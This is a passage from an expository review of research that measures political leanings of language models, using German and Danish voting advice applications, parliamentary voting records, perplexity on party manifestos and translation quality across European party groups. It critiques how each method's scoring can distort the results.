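Shortly before the February 2025 federal election, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) had three models answer that election's Wahl-O-Mat five times each for *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its R1 model. The scores below include double weights. BSW is a new party that combines left-wing economics with restrictive views on immigration.

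| Party | GPT-4o (%) | DeepSeek V3 (%) | R1-Distill-Llama (%) | Average (%) | Net agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 80 | 85 | 74 | 79 | +59 |
| Social Democrats (SPD) | 75 | 86 | 68 | 77 | +53 |
| The Left | 81 | 78 | 70 | 76 | +52 |
| BSW | 65 | 67 | 57 | 63 | +26 |
| Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) | 48 | 45 | 49 | 47 | −5 |
| Free Democrats (FDP) | 41 | 44 | 52 | 45 | −9 |
| AfD | 27 | 25 | 32 | 28 | −44 |

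Rozado's European averages could not show whether models disagreed with Christian Democrats too or only with the radical right. Here, the models gave the CDU/CSU's answer about as often as the opposite one, but contradicted the AfD far more often than they agreed with it. The order of the top three parties is less certain. GPT-4o's score with the Left had a standard deviation of 11.8 points over the five runs, so the Left's one-point lead over the Greens is too small to rank one above the other.

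In *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Kurtulus and Kruspe put each of the same 38 statements to the models 100 times. With German prompts, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the Greens' answer to 84% of the statements, the SPD's to 76%, the Left's to 66%, the CDU/CSU's and FDP's to 45% each, and the AfD's to 26%. For DeepSeek's chat model, the figures were 63% for the Greens, 71% for the SPD, 61% for the Left, 50% for the CDU/CSU, 29% for the FDP and 26% for the AfD. They tested xAI's Grok 3 Mini only in English, where it matched the Greens on 66% of the statements, the SPD on 63%, the CDU/CSU on 37% and the AfD on 11%.

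These percentages look like Wahl-O-Mat scores but have a different baseline. Kurtulus and Kruspe counted only identical answers, so random answers would match a party a third of the time, and a model that was always neutral would score close to zero with most parties. This may explain why GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek matched every party more often in German than in English, even parties that contradict each other. Replacing neutral answers with definite ones can raise every score, whereas changing answers from "agree" to "disagree" would have raised some and lowered others.

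Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, tested open models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, along with the reasoning model S1, and reduced each model's party scores to one number. They divided an imaginary parliament's seats in proportion to the model's agreement with five parties, and then averaged the parties' positions:

θ = (p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + … + p₅n₅) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₅)

Here nᵢ is a party's number of seats, and pᵢ is −1 for the Left, −0.5 for the SPD, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the CDU/CSU and 1 for the AfD, following the seating order in parliament. All the models leaned left, by an average of 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), 14% for those with 32 billion and 22% for the larger ones.

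The formula cannot produce a lean much larger than 22%, so that figure is less mild than it sounds. A party that agreed fully with the Left, 75% with the SPD and Greens, and 35% with the CDU/CSU and AfD would score only 27% to the left, because partial agreement with the other parties pulls the average towards the centre. The same formula gives 20% for Dormuth and colleagues' average scores.

Exler and colleagues conclude that political bias increases with model size. Some of that increase could come from larger models answering more consistently. A small model that answers erratically scores near 50% with every party, so all five parties get equal seats and θ is zero. A large model with the same leaning but steadier answers will score further left.

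*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) addresses the small number of statements in a single Wahl-O-Mat by combining those for ten state elections and one federal election from 2021 to 2023, for a total of 418 statements. If we treat the statements as a random sample of those the editors might have chosen, a score of 75% has a standard error of about seven percentage points with 38 statements and two with 418. Asking a model about the same 38 statements 100 times does not reduce this error.

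One study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Sonnet and two models from the Canadian company Cohere. All six leaned towards the left and the Greens and agreed least with the AfD. When the prompt introduced the user as Friedrich Merz, then the leader of the CDU/CSU in parliament, agreement with the CDU/CSU rose by 8.7 percentage points. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) had found a similar leaning on the Wahl-O-Mat for that year's European election, especially in the largest model.

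### What newer German studies add

Newer models have replaced those in the German tests, so these percentages are now historical. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) found that biases in GPT models both persisted and changed across updates.

Grok in particular needs retesting. In *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen*, Fratzscher (2026) asked five chatbots which of four possible German governments would do best on 37 economic and social indicators. SuperGrok 4.1 chose an AfD majority on 24 of them. DeepSeek did so once, and ChatGPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Microsoft's Copilot never did. This makes the older finding that Grok was closest to the Greens a poor guide to the newer product. It does not prove that Grok's policy answers have moved to the right, because judging the effects of a government is a different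 task from answering the Wahl-O-Mat.

Two German benchmarks from 2026 use the Wahl-O-Mat to test a model's knowledge of party positions rather than its own leaning. *MÖVE* (2026) contains 4,788 positions taken by 64 parties in four federal elections. It does not ask for the model's own position, so that the prompt cannot introduce a bias. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) likewise gives a model a statement, a party and an election year and asks how the party answered. Like scoring the vignettes, these tests do not measure where the model itself stands, so a good result is not evidence of neutrality.

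The party answers from 2025 are public, and a newer model may have learned them in training. A rerun would therefore be more convincing if it used statements from an election held after the model's training data ends.

### Agreement with several left parties

The SPD, the Greens and the Left often give the same answer, so when a model shows high agreement with all three, much of the same evidence is being counted three times. When Kurtulus and Kruspe reduced all the answers to two dimensions, these three parties formed a cluster.

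Suppose two left-wing parties give the same answer to 30 of the 38 statements and opposite answers to the other eight. A model that matches them on 25 of the 30, and matches each party on four of the eight, scores 76% with both. If it matches one party on six of the eight instead, the scores become 82% and 71%. The shared statements place the model on the left, but only the eight disputed ones can show which of the two parties it is closer to. In 2025, for example, military aid to Ukraine separated the SPD and Greens from the Left Party.

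Researchers should therefore publish how often the parties agree with each other alongside how often the model agrees with each party. If the SPD and the Greens agree on 80% of the statements, a model that agrees with the SPD on 77% is no closer to the SPD than the Greens are. The data are already available, and Wagschal and König (2014) used Wahl-O-Mat answers in *Alle gleich?* to analyse how much German parties' programmes differ.

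The statements themselves can also produce a misleading resemblance to a party. At least ten of the 38 in 2025 concerned whether to keep an existing policy, such as subsidies for renewable energy or the constitutional limit on public debt. A model that tends to favour current law would match the SPD and Greens on the subsidies but the CDU/CSU on the debt limit. Comparing its answers on policies the left wants to keep with its answers on policies the right wants to keep would show whether it leans left or towards the status quo.

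### A Danish test

Danish voting advice applications match voters with individual candidates as well as parties. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues gave Danish candidate questionnaires to models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026). They placed the answers on an economic left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. All the models were at the centre or to its left, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

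This supports the German finding with newer data and another party system, but it does not settle which Danish party the models most resemble. The Social Democrats favor strict immigration policies and The Alternative does not, so a model's answers on immigration would be better evidence of which one it resembles than its distance from each party on a map.

### Refusals and forced answers

Some models decline to take sides, and a researcher has to decide how to score that. Suppose a model refuses ten statements and answers 28. It gives the same answer as a party on 21 of those and the opposite one on seven, and the party is never neutral. The same replies then produce three different scores:

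| Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|
| Drop them, as the Wahl-O-Mat does with skipped statements | 75% |
| Count them as neutral, as Batzner and colleagues did | 68% |
| Count only identical answers, as Kurtulus and Kruspe did | 55% |

Researchers can also rephrase the prompt until the model answers. DeepSeek V3 replied that it was neutral because an AI cannot give personal opinions, so Dormuth and colleagues told it to take the role of a voter. Its agreement with the AfD was then 25%. If they had recorded "neutral" for every statement, the agreement would have been at least 50%.

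Instructing a model to answer questions it would otherwise refuse reveals a leaning that might affect other tasks, such as summarising a debate. But a user who simply asks for the model's opinion would get a refusal. A study should report how often the model refuses without the instruction, separately from where its forced answers place it.

### Rewording the statements

Placing a model also assumes that it responds to the policy rather than to the wording. Much of the current practice for checking this goes back to *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024), which collected 239 statements from VAAs in Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Switzerland, and tested models by OpenAI, Meta, Google and Mistral on English translations.

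Each statement had three paraphrases, a negation, and a version with the opposite meaning but no "not". A model that agrees that the top tax rate should rise should also agree with a paraphrase, and should disagree with both "the top tax rate should not rise" and "the top tax rate should fall". A model that agrees with all of them tends to agree regardless of content and has no stable position on tax.

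They also used six different instructions, some asking for the model's opinion and others asking it to classify the statement. Each instruction came in two versions with the answer options in opposite orders, because some models tend to choose whichever option comes first or last. They generated 30 responses to each prompt and tested whether the more frequent answer could be due to chance. If a model chose between two options at random, one of them would appear at least 21 times in 30 only about 4% of the time.

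Ceron and colleagues measured a model's leaning using only the statements on which it passed all the tests. Larger models were more reliable, so consistency may explain part of the effect of size that Exler and colleagues found. The larger models also agreed more with left-leaning parties overall, but not on every subject. They favoured environmental protection, the welfare state, a liberal society and tougher law and order, and had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy.

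Dropping the statements that a model answers unreliably may leave each model with a different set, so one model's score could depend mainly on statements about the environment and another's on statements about crime. Comparing models fairly requires scoring them only on the statements they all answered reliably, and reporting how many remain.

The German tests of 2025 used only some of these checks. Dormuth and colleagues repeated each prompt five times, and Kurtulus and Kruspe 100 times, but repeating one wording cannot show how the model would answer a different one. Kurtulus and Kruspe recommend testing paraphrases next.

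### Spacing between answers

A questionnaire with degrees of agreement requires another decision, which is how far "agree" is from "strongly agree". Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Distances*, examined this for the Kandidattest, a major Danish VAA. It has 29 questions and four possible answers. They coded the answers like this:

| Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
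|---|---|---|---|
| −(1 + α) | −1 | 1 | 1 + α |

The number α is the distance between an ordinary and a strong answer. The Kandidattest in effect sets it to 1, adds up the distances between a voter's answers and a candidate's, and recommends the candidate with the smallest total.

Suppose a voter answers "agree" to two questions. Candidate A strongly agrees with both, which gives a distance of 2α from the voter. Candidate B agrees with one and disagrees with the other, which gives a distance of 2. Candidate A is closer if α is 0.5, the two tie if α is 1, and candidate B is closer if α is 2. The choice of α can therefore change which candidate is closer, even when all the answers stay the same.

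Knudsen and colleagues simulated voters by randomly changing some of the answers of 858 real candidates from the 2026 election. Doubling α to 2 changed the top candidate, or the set of tied candidates, for 37.7% of these voters and the top party for 21.9%. Halving α to 0.5 changed the top candidate or tied set for 28.2% and the top party for 16.6%. Small values of α favoured The Alternative, whose number of top matches rose by up to 19.6%, and large values favoured the Social Democrats.

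The study did not test language models, but Brandl and colleagues' models were near these same two parties. The spacing alone could change which party is closest to a model that lies between them. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the result with several values of α, which requires no new answers from the model.

Scoring the Wahl-O-Mat's three options involves a similar choice. The Wahl-O-Mat gives half the points when one answer is neutral and the other is definite, whereas Kurtulus and Kruspe's method gives none.

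### Comparing scores across countries

A model that scores 77% with Germany's SPD and 66% with Denmark's Social Democrats is not necessarily closer to the German party, because the two countries' questionnaires calculate agreement differently. If a model and a party take the same side on every question but always differ in strength, they score 75% on Denmark's Kandidattest and 100% on Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which does not record strength. If they mildly disagree on every question, they score 50% in Denmark and 0% in Germany. Switzerland's Smartvote (2026) codes its four answers as 0, 25, 75 and 100, the same relative spacing as the Danish test. Austria's wahlkabine.at multiplies the user's answer by the party's and by weights from both. A neutral answer contributes zero, so a model that always answers neutrally gains no points with any party.

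Using one formula everywhere would not solve the problem, because the parties and statements would still differ. A left-leaning model's highest score will tend to be higher in a country with four left-wing parties than in a country with one, because it has more chances of a close match. Editors also choose statements that divide their own country's parties, so the same model could score lower in a country where the statements split the left.

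Candidates' answers are a better basis for comparison. A researcher could measure how close each Social Democratic candidate is to the party's average answers, then see where the model would rank among them. Saying that a model is closer to the party average than 40% of the party's candidates would mean much the same in Denmark and Switzerland, even if the questionnaires differ. The Kandidattest already includes candidates' answers, and *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) uses answers from 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The Wahl-O-Mat has only one official answer per party, so this method would require a separate survey of candidates in Germany.

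## Placing a model by parliamentary votes and party texts

Parliaments vote on far more questions than any voting questionnaire contains, and the parties' answers are on record. For *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, published in January 2026, Jieying Chen and colleagues had language models vote on thousands of real motions from the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. They then used the votes to place the models among those countries' parties on the CHES scales. They call the three data sets PoliBias:

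| Parliament | Years | Motions | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

### Voting on real motions

Unlike the Wahl-O-Mat, whose editors choose its statements, the data sets aim to include every motion from the period. But members of parliament choose what to table, and opposition parties have more reason to table motions than governing parties, whose ministers can often act without one. The sample may therefore favour subjects the opposition wanted to raise.

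A motion usually begins with a preamble and a list of reasons, and ends with operative clauses that state what the government should do. Chen and colleagues gave the models only the operative clauses, because the rest often contains persuasive language. But a clause asking ministers to report on the matter before the summer means little without the text that precedes it, and the model still has to vote on it.

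The researchers prompted the model to vote on each motion and to reply only "for" or "against". In the Spanish test it could also abstain, as Spanish deputies can. A "for" vote counts as +1, an "against" vote as −1 and an abstention as 0. The Spanish records list over 270,000 votes by individual deputies, so the researchers used the majority vote within each party as the party's vote.

The study tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one model made for Norwegian, and one made for Spanish. All were small or old when the study appeared, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models. The results are therefore more useful for judging the method than for describing the chatbots people use now.

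### From votes to expert scores

Each party has both votes and CHES scores, while a model has only votes. Chen and colleagues therefore used partial least squares regression to derive a formula that predicts the parties' scores from their votes, which they could then apply to the models.

For a single CHES scale, the method begins by giving every motion a weight and adding up the weighted votes:

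component = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

Here v₁ is the vote on motion 1, and the weight w₁ is proportional to the covariance between the parties' votes on that motion and their CHES scores. A motion that right-wing parties supported and left-wing parties opposed gets a large positive weight. The reverse pattern gives a large negative weight, and a motion that every party supported gets zero. The method then fits a straight line that converts the component into a CHES score. It can add components to capture what the first one missed and can handle the economic and GAL–TAN scales together.

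Partial least squares suits the purpose better than principal component analysis because it finds voting patterns that covary with the experts' scores. Principal component analysis uses only the votes, and its main component might separate government from opposition.

To check the formula, the researchers left out one party at a time, fitted the formula to the others, and predicted the missing party's scores. The predictions explained between 81% and 97% of the variance in the scores. If a country's parties have a standard deviation of 2.5 points on a scale, the typical error for a party is about 0.4 to 1.1 points. Using ridge regression instead put the models in very similar positions.

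### Where the models landed

| Country | Closest parties on the map | Highest voting agreement | Lowest voting agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | On economics: D66, GreenLeft–Labour, Volt. On GAL–TAN: DENK, Christian Union, Christian Democrats | Socialist Party, Party for the Animals, GreenLeft–Labour, DENK | Party for Freedom, Forum for Democracy |
| Norway | Labour, Socialist Left, Red, Greens | Red, Socialist Left, Greens | Conservatives, Progress Party |
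| Spain | Socialists, Republican Left of Catalonia, Junts | Left-wing parties | People's Party, Vox |

In all three countries, the models' votes matched those of left-wing parties most often and those of right-wing parties least often. This was also true of the models made for Norwegian and Spanish, and it agrees with the German questionnaire results. The Spanish map also places the models near two Catalan separatist parties, but neither axis measures the territorial conflict, so this position is not evidence that the models support Catalan independence.

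Chen and colleagues' Dutch map does not support their conclusion that models hold centre-left economic and liberal cultural positions everywhere. The models' economic scores run from about 4 to 6, on both sides of the scale's midpoint. Their GAL–TAN scores run from about 5 to 6, while the progressive Dutch parties score 1 or 2.

### A central score without centrist views

Once fitted, the formula for each scale is a constant plus a weighted sum of votes. A small invented parliament shows what that can do to an unusual voter. Its right-wing party tables motions 1 and 2, its left-wing party tables motions 3 and 4, and the fitted formula is:

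score = 5 + v₁ + v₂ − v₃ − v₄

| Voter | Motion 1 | Motion 2 | Motion 3 | Motion 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-wing party | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 9 |
| Left-wing party | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Always "for" | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 5 |
| Always "against" | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 5 |
| Coin-flipper | random | random | random | random | 5 on average |

The last three voters have no political views, yet all of them look like centrists. Adding motions tends to make the coin-flipper look even more centrist. With four motions, its score has a standard deviation of 2 points, so it is often well away from 5. With 400 motions that each count for a hundredth of a point, the parties are still at 1 and 9, but the coin-flipper's standard deviation falls to 0.2. Random voting on thousands of motions would therefore produce a tight cluster of models in the middle of a map.

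A model that votes for every motion can score away from the centre. If the left tables three of the four motions, the formula becomes 5 + v₁ − v₂ − v₃ − v₄, and voting for all four gives a score of 3, which looks like a moderately left-wing position.

Voting agreement has a similar weakness, because a program that always votes "for" agrees with each party on exactly the share of motions that the party supported. If a left-wing opposition party supported 70% of motions and a governing conservative party 40%, the program would appear to side with the left. A tendency to vote "for" could have produced part of the ordering in the study, although the models were not voting at random, since random votes would agree with every party about half the time.

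Some evidence suggests that models have this preference. In *ParlAI Vote*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how members of the European Parliament had voted, given their speeches in the debate. They read the explanations that GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 wrote for their wrong predictions, and found that the models tended to choose "for" when unsure. More of the errors came from relying on keywords, such as treating "climate" as a sign of support and "national sovereignty" as a sign of opposition. This evidence is only suggestive, because predicting someone else's vote is a different task from casting one, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

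Newer models can have the opposite tendency. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, two of nine flagship models voted no on 83% to 94% of Swiss referendum proposals, at similar rates whether the proposal was progressive or conservative.

### Checks for unusual voters

The simplest check is to place three hypothetical voters on the same map as the models: one that always votes "for", one that always votes "against" and one that votes at random. This requires no new model answers, because the researcher already has the formula. If a model lands close to one of the three, its position is weak evidence of a political view. PoliBias does not include these reference points.

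Chen and colleagues tested five changes to the prompt. They replaced "for" and "against" with "agree" and "disagree", "support" and "oppose", or "favourable" and "detrimental", added detail to the instruction, and reversed the order of the options. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini rarely changed their votes, the smaller models changed more, and the maps stayed nearly the same. But a model that approves of everything would also vote consistently in all five tests, because it would answer "agree" or "support" instead of "for".

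Negating the motions, as Ceron and colleagues did with questionnaire statements, would show whether a model gives the same answer regardless of content. The share of motions on which the answer reverses would indicate how much of the model's voting record reflects the content.

Chen and colleagues also measured each model's certainty, using the probabilities that it assigned to the two answers:

certainty = larger probability / (probability of "for" + probability of "against")

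Certainty runs from 0.5 for an even split to 1. The two GPT models were usually close to 1, which the study interprets as strong and stable ideological commitment. However, a model that always voted "for" would also score 1, so high certainty shows that a model would give the same answer again but doesn't show why.

Another approach is to report how much a voter's record varies as well as its average position. *B-Call* (2025) does this for legislators. It subtracts the chamber's average vote from the legislator's vote and reverses the sign on left-wing votes, so that positive numbers always mean right. The rescaled mean of these differences is the legislator's position, and their standard deviation measures how consistent the votes are.

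Suppose a chamber passes one right-wing and one left-wing motion by 80% to 20%, and rejects another of each by the same margin. If a vote for counts as +1 and a vote against as −1, the average vote is +0.6 on the motions that pass and −0.6 on those that fail. A centrist who always votes with the majority differs from the average by 0.4 on every motion. A voter who always votes for differs by 0.4 on the motions that pass and by 1.6 on those that fail. Differences on left-wing and right-wing motions are given opposite signs, so both voters have a mean of zero. The standard deviation, before rescaling, is 0.4 for the centrist and about 1.2 for the voter who always votes for.

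A large spread could still have more than one cause. Aldahoul and colleagues point out that political scientists distinguish voters with no opinions, voters with mostly moderate opinions, and voters whose strong opinions cancel out. Their American test used 1,221 votes in Congress and let models abstain. Shuffling the three options made little difference except for the smallest model, so a preference for a position in the list does not explain their results. Separating strong opinions from no opinions requires looking at topics one by one. A model with real but mixed views should be consistently left-wing on some topics and consistently right-wing on others.

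### Few parties and many motions

The leave-one-out test shows that the formula works for a party it has not seen. Parties vote in blocs, however, and the formula depends on this. Suppose every party in the invented parliament votes the same way on motions 1 and 2. Then another formula fits the parties equally well:

score = 5 + 2v₁ − v₃ − v₄

A model that supports motion 1 and opposes the other three scores 7 on the original formula and 9 on this one. The parties' votes cannot show which formula is right, because no party votes differently on motion 1 than on motion 2. With thousands of motions and between 9 and 15 parties, many different sets of weights will fit.

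The ridge regression offers only limited reassurance, because both methods tend to spread weight evenly over motions on which the parties voted alike. They would probably agree even if that was the wrong choice for a model. A better test would fit the formula to two random halves of the motions and compare where the two fits place the same model. Legislators who often defy their party would also be good test cases if experts scored them, because their votes are less predictable than a party's.

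### The Dutch result

The Dutch models vote most often with left-wing parties but land near the middle of GAL–TAN. Inconsistent voting could explain part of this. If a model casts the same vote as a party with probability a, regardless of the motion, its expected score is:

model's score = c + (2a − 1) × (party's score − c)

The expected score of a model that votes by coin flip is c. If c is 5 and a party scores 1.5, a model that agrees with the party 70% of the time scores 3.6. Its errors move its score 2.1 points towards the centre, even though it may agree with that party more often than with any other.

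Errors of this kind can move a model only as far as the coin-flipper's position. A model can reach 5 or 6 only if the coin-flipper's position is at least that high or something else moves the model in the traditional direction. Always voting "for" would do so if the weights on the GAL–TAN scale have a positive sum.

The models may also be less culturally liberal than GreenLeft–Labour. DENK, a party with many voters of immigrant background, is among the parties the models agree with most and is close to them on GAL–TAN. The Socialist Party likewise combines left-wing economics with less liberal cultural views than the Greens. If the models agreed with the left mainly on housing, wages and health care, and were divided on migration and farming, both the agreement scores and the map would be right.

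The published results are not enough to decide between these explanations. Separate agreement scores for economic and cultural motions would help, as would the map position of a voter who always votes "for". Without these, the voting evidence that the models leaned left is stronger than the map evidence that they were culturally moderate.

As with the Wahl-O-Mat, a new run should use motions from after a model's training data ends. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses a similar split by date, building model agents from Swiss political records up to December 2023 and testing them on 12 proposals put to a popular vote between January 2024 and February 2026.

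### Changing the sponsor

PoliBias also measures whether a party's name changes a model's vote. The researchers presented each motion again as coming from every party in turn, without changing the text. They compared the answers with those given when the prompt named no party:

Entity Bias Index = 100 × average of (answer with the party's name − answer without it)

A vote "for" counts as 1 and "against" as 0. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions when no party is named and 480 when the prompt attributes them to Vox, the index for Vox is −12 percentage points. Subtracting cancels out the model's baseline support for the motions, so this test doesn't require CHES scores or a fitted formula.

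Naming a right-wing party most often reduced the models' support for a motion. The effect was clearest for the Dutch VVD, SGP, Party for Freedom and Forum for Democracy, the Norwegian Conservatives and Progress Party, and Spain's People's Party and Vox. Naming right-wing parties strongly reduced GPT-4o mini's support in all three countries. When naming a party increased support, the change was smaller and less related to ideology. Llama 2 became more favourable to motions from many parties, including the Dutch farmers' party BBB.

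A habit of voting "for" could explain why losses were larger than gains, because a model that already supports 90% of motions can rise by at most 10 percentage points but can fall by 90. The habit cannot explain why the losses were larger for parties on the right.

Mentioning any sponsor may also affect the answer. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model became less supportive of motions when they were attributed to almost any Spanish party, and Mistral's did the same for nearly every Norwegian party. Subtracting a country's average index from each party's index would remove this general effect, as would including an invented party as a control. If a model's index is −15 for Vox and −12 for an invented party, only three points of the drop are specific to Vox.

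The index can also hide changes, because a switch from "for" to "against" on one motion cancels the reverse switch on another, so the study's charts show gains and losses separately. The Spanish model Águila had both small gains and moderate losses for most of the same parties, which suggests that naming a sponsor made its votes less stable as well as less favourable.

A drop in support when the sponsor is named can be fair. A human legislator reading a short clause about reviewing the cost of asylum housing would also want to know who wrote it, because the sponsor's record suggests the purpose of the review. The drop is more troubling when the motion is clear by itself, such as one to raise the minimum wage by 5%. Testing clear and vague motions separately would show how much of the effect comes from reasonable inference.

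The finding matters for studies that use a model as a rater. Rozado had GPT-4o mini rate the tone of texts about named European parties. If a right-wing party's name affects these ratings as it affected the model's votes, the model could rate the same praise as less positive when it is about a right-wing party. Swapping the party names in a sample of the texts would test this.

### How well models predict party texts

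Some measures avoid asking for opinions altogether. A language model assigns a probability to every next token in a text, so researchers can measure how well it predicts what different parties write. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−log₂ P / L)

P is the probability the model gives to the whole text, and L is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

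In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) propose that a fair model should predict all parties' texts equally well. They tested five Gemma, Qwen and Llama base models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, along with the instruction-tuned version of each. The texts included party manifestos since 2018 and speeches in national parliaments since 2022.

Text length could distort the comparison. A model predicts words more easily when it has seen more of the preceding text, so a party that writes long passages would seem more predictable per character. Lerner and Yvon found this pattern and corrected for it by sampling texts so that every party in a language had a similar distribution of lengths. After the correction, predictability still differed significantly between parties in most languages. The exceptions were mostly languages with few texts left.

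They looked most closely at Portugal. The table gives the average number of bits that the base version of Llama 3.1 70B needs to encode a text, where more bits mean a worse prediction. The two columns use texts of different lengths, so the averages can only be compared within a column.

| Party | Speeches | Manifestos |
|---|---|---|
| Left Bloc (radical left) | 574 | 125 |
| Communists | 539 | 120 |
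| Livre (green left) | 598 | 122 |
| Socialists (centre-left) | 521 | 117 |
| PAN (animal rights and environment) | 570 | 113 |
| Social Democrats (centre-right) | 556 | 126 |
| Liberal Initiative | 579 | 127 |
| CDS (conservative) | 596 | 124 |
| Chega (far right) | 592 | 141 |

Lerner and Yvon's figures only partly support their claim that the Left Bloc and Chega are the hardest to predict. Chega's manifestos are the hardest for all ten models, but Livre's and the CDS's speeches are slightly harder to predict than Chega's. The Left Bloc is near the middle for both manifestos and speeches. The Communists are easier to predict than the centre-right Social Democrats, so a radical programme does not by itself make a text hard to predict.

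To compare party families across ten languages, they ranked five families in each language by how well the model predicted their manifestos. The best family got 4 points and the worst got 0, so a model with no consistent preference would average 2. The ranges across the ten models were:

| Party family | Average points |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0–3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4–3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5–2.2 |
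| Liberal | 1.5–2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4–0.8 |

The pattern resembles a preference for established parties over radical ones, except that liberals also do poorly. It is not a left–right pattern, since conservatives do better than the socialist left.

Style is the main alternative explanation for the gap in perplexity between parties. Unusual names, slang, sarcasm and broken sentences all raise perplexity, and stock phrases lower it. Parties also write about different subjects, and newspapers quote large parties more often, so a model may have seen more sentences like theirs. Correcting for length removes none of these differences. A stronger test would rewrite each party's policies in the same plain style and check whether the gap remains.

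Even if a perplexity gap remained after such a test, it would show how familiar each party's language is to the model, not whether the model agrees with the party. A model can complete a famous campaign slogan almost perfectly and still argue against the candidate, so perplexity does not give the model a position on any axis.

The scores of the base and instruction-tuned versions were almost perfectly correlated, so Lerner and Yvon conclude that the unfairness comes from pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. This is convincing for predictability, but a model's political answers may not come from the same stage. In Rozado's European study, base models favoured left-wing parties only slightly, while conversational models favoured them strongly.

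### Translating speeches from different parties

If a party's language is unfamiliar to a model, the model may also serve that party's voters less well. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, tested this with translation. They collected 72,234 sentences from European Parliament debates between 2009 and 2011, each in 21 languages and labelled with the speaker's party group. Five instruction-tuned models translated the 23,386 sentences from 2011 in all 420 directions, such as Danish to Greek.

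Two automatic measures compared the translations with the parliament's own versions. BLEU counts overlapping words and phrases, while COMET is a trained model that also looks at the source sentence. These scores are hard to compare between language pairs, so the researchers ranked the eight party groups within each pair. The best-translated group got 7 points and the worst got 0, so each group would average 3.5 if the model translated them all equally well.

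The results for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, with its perplexity on the same debates from the later study, were:

| Party group | Perplexity | BLEU into English | Rank points, BLEU | Rank points, COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Left | 22.7 | 39.8 | 1.06 | 0.34 |
| Greens and regionalists | 24.4 | 39.9 | 3.81 | 1.06 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 20.4 | 41.6 | 5.08 | 5.47 |
| Liberals | 23.8 | 41.1 | 4.73 | 5.16 |
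| European People's Party (centre-right) | 20.4 | 41.3 | 4.65 | 5.81 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 24.9 | 40.1 | 3.33 | 4.32 |
| Freedom and Democracy (Eurosceptic right) | 20.5 | 41.5 | 3.33 | 3.44 |
| Non-attached, including the far right | 25.2 | 39.8 | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The three largest groups, from the centre-left to the centre-right, got the best translations, while the United Left and the non-attached members scored badly with every model. The Greens also scored near the bottom on COMET, even though models often agree with Green parties in questionnaires, so agreeing with a party evidently does not guarantee translating its speeches well.

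Rank points exaggerate the differences, because a group that is always slightly worse than the others gets 0, just like one that is always far worse. The best and worst groups differ by less than two BLEU points on translation into English. The source language matters much more, as the same model scores 48.7 translating Spanish into English and 33.2 translating Lithuanian.

The groups also discuss different subjects, so Lerner and Yvon used the parliamentary committee attached to each speech as a stand-in for its topic. For the same Llama model, party group still had a statistically significant effect in 411 of the 420 directions on COMET and 288 on BLEU. The effect also depended on the topic in most directions, so no single party gap holds across subjects. With over 23,000 sentences, even very small differences can be statistically significant.

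The groups also differ in the mix of languages their members speak. The Eurosceptic group included the UK Independence Party, whose members spoke English, so the English text used to judge their speeches was often the original rather than a translation. Excluding translations into a speech's original language did not change the overall ranking, and party group remained significant in most translation directions after a separate adjustment for original language. Neither step accounts for style. If speakers on the radical left use more idioms and longer sentences, any translator might do worse with them.

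The later study found that groups with higher perplexity tended to get worse translations. When it measured perplexity given the source sentence, the rank correlations ranged from −0.52 to −0.95. With only eight groups, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, and many of these are not. The Liberals are a clear exception in the table, with high perplexity and good translations.

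Lerner and Yvon call for human judges to confirm the translation results on a smaller sample. The judges should look for changes in political meaning, which may not show up in an average score. Translating "limit immigration" as "stop immigration" may barely lower the BLEU score, but it misstates the party's policy.

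## Whether questionnaire answers predict choices on real referendums

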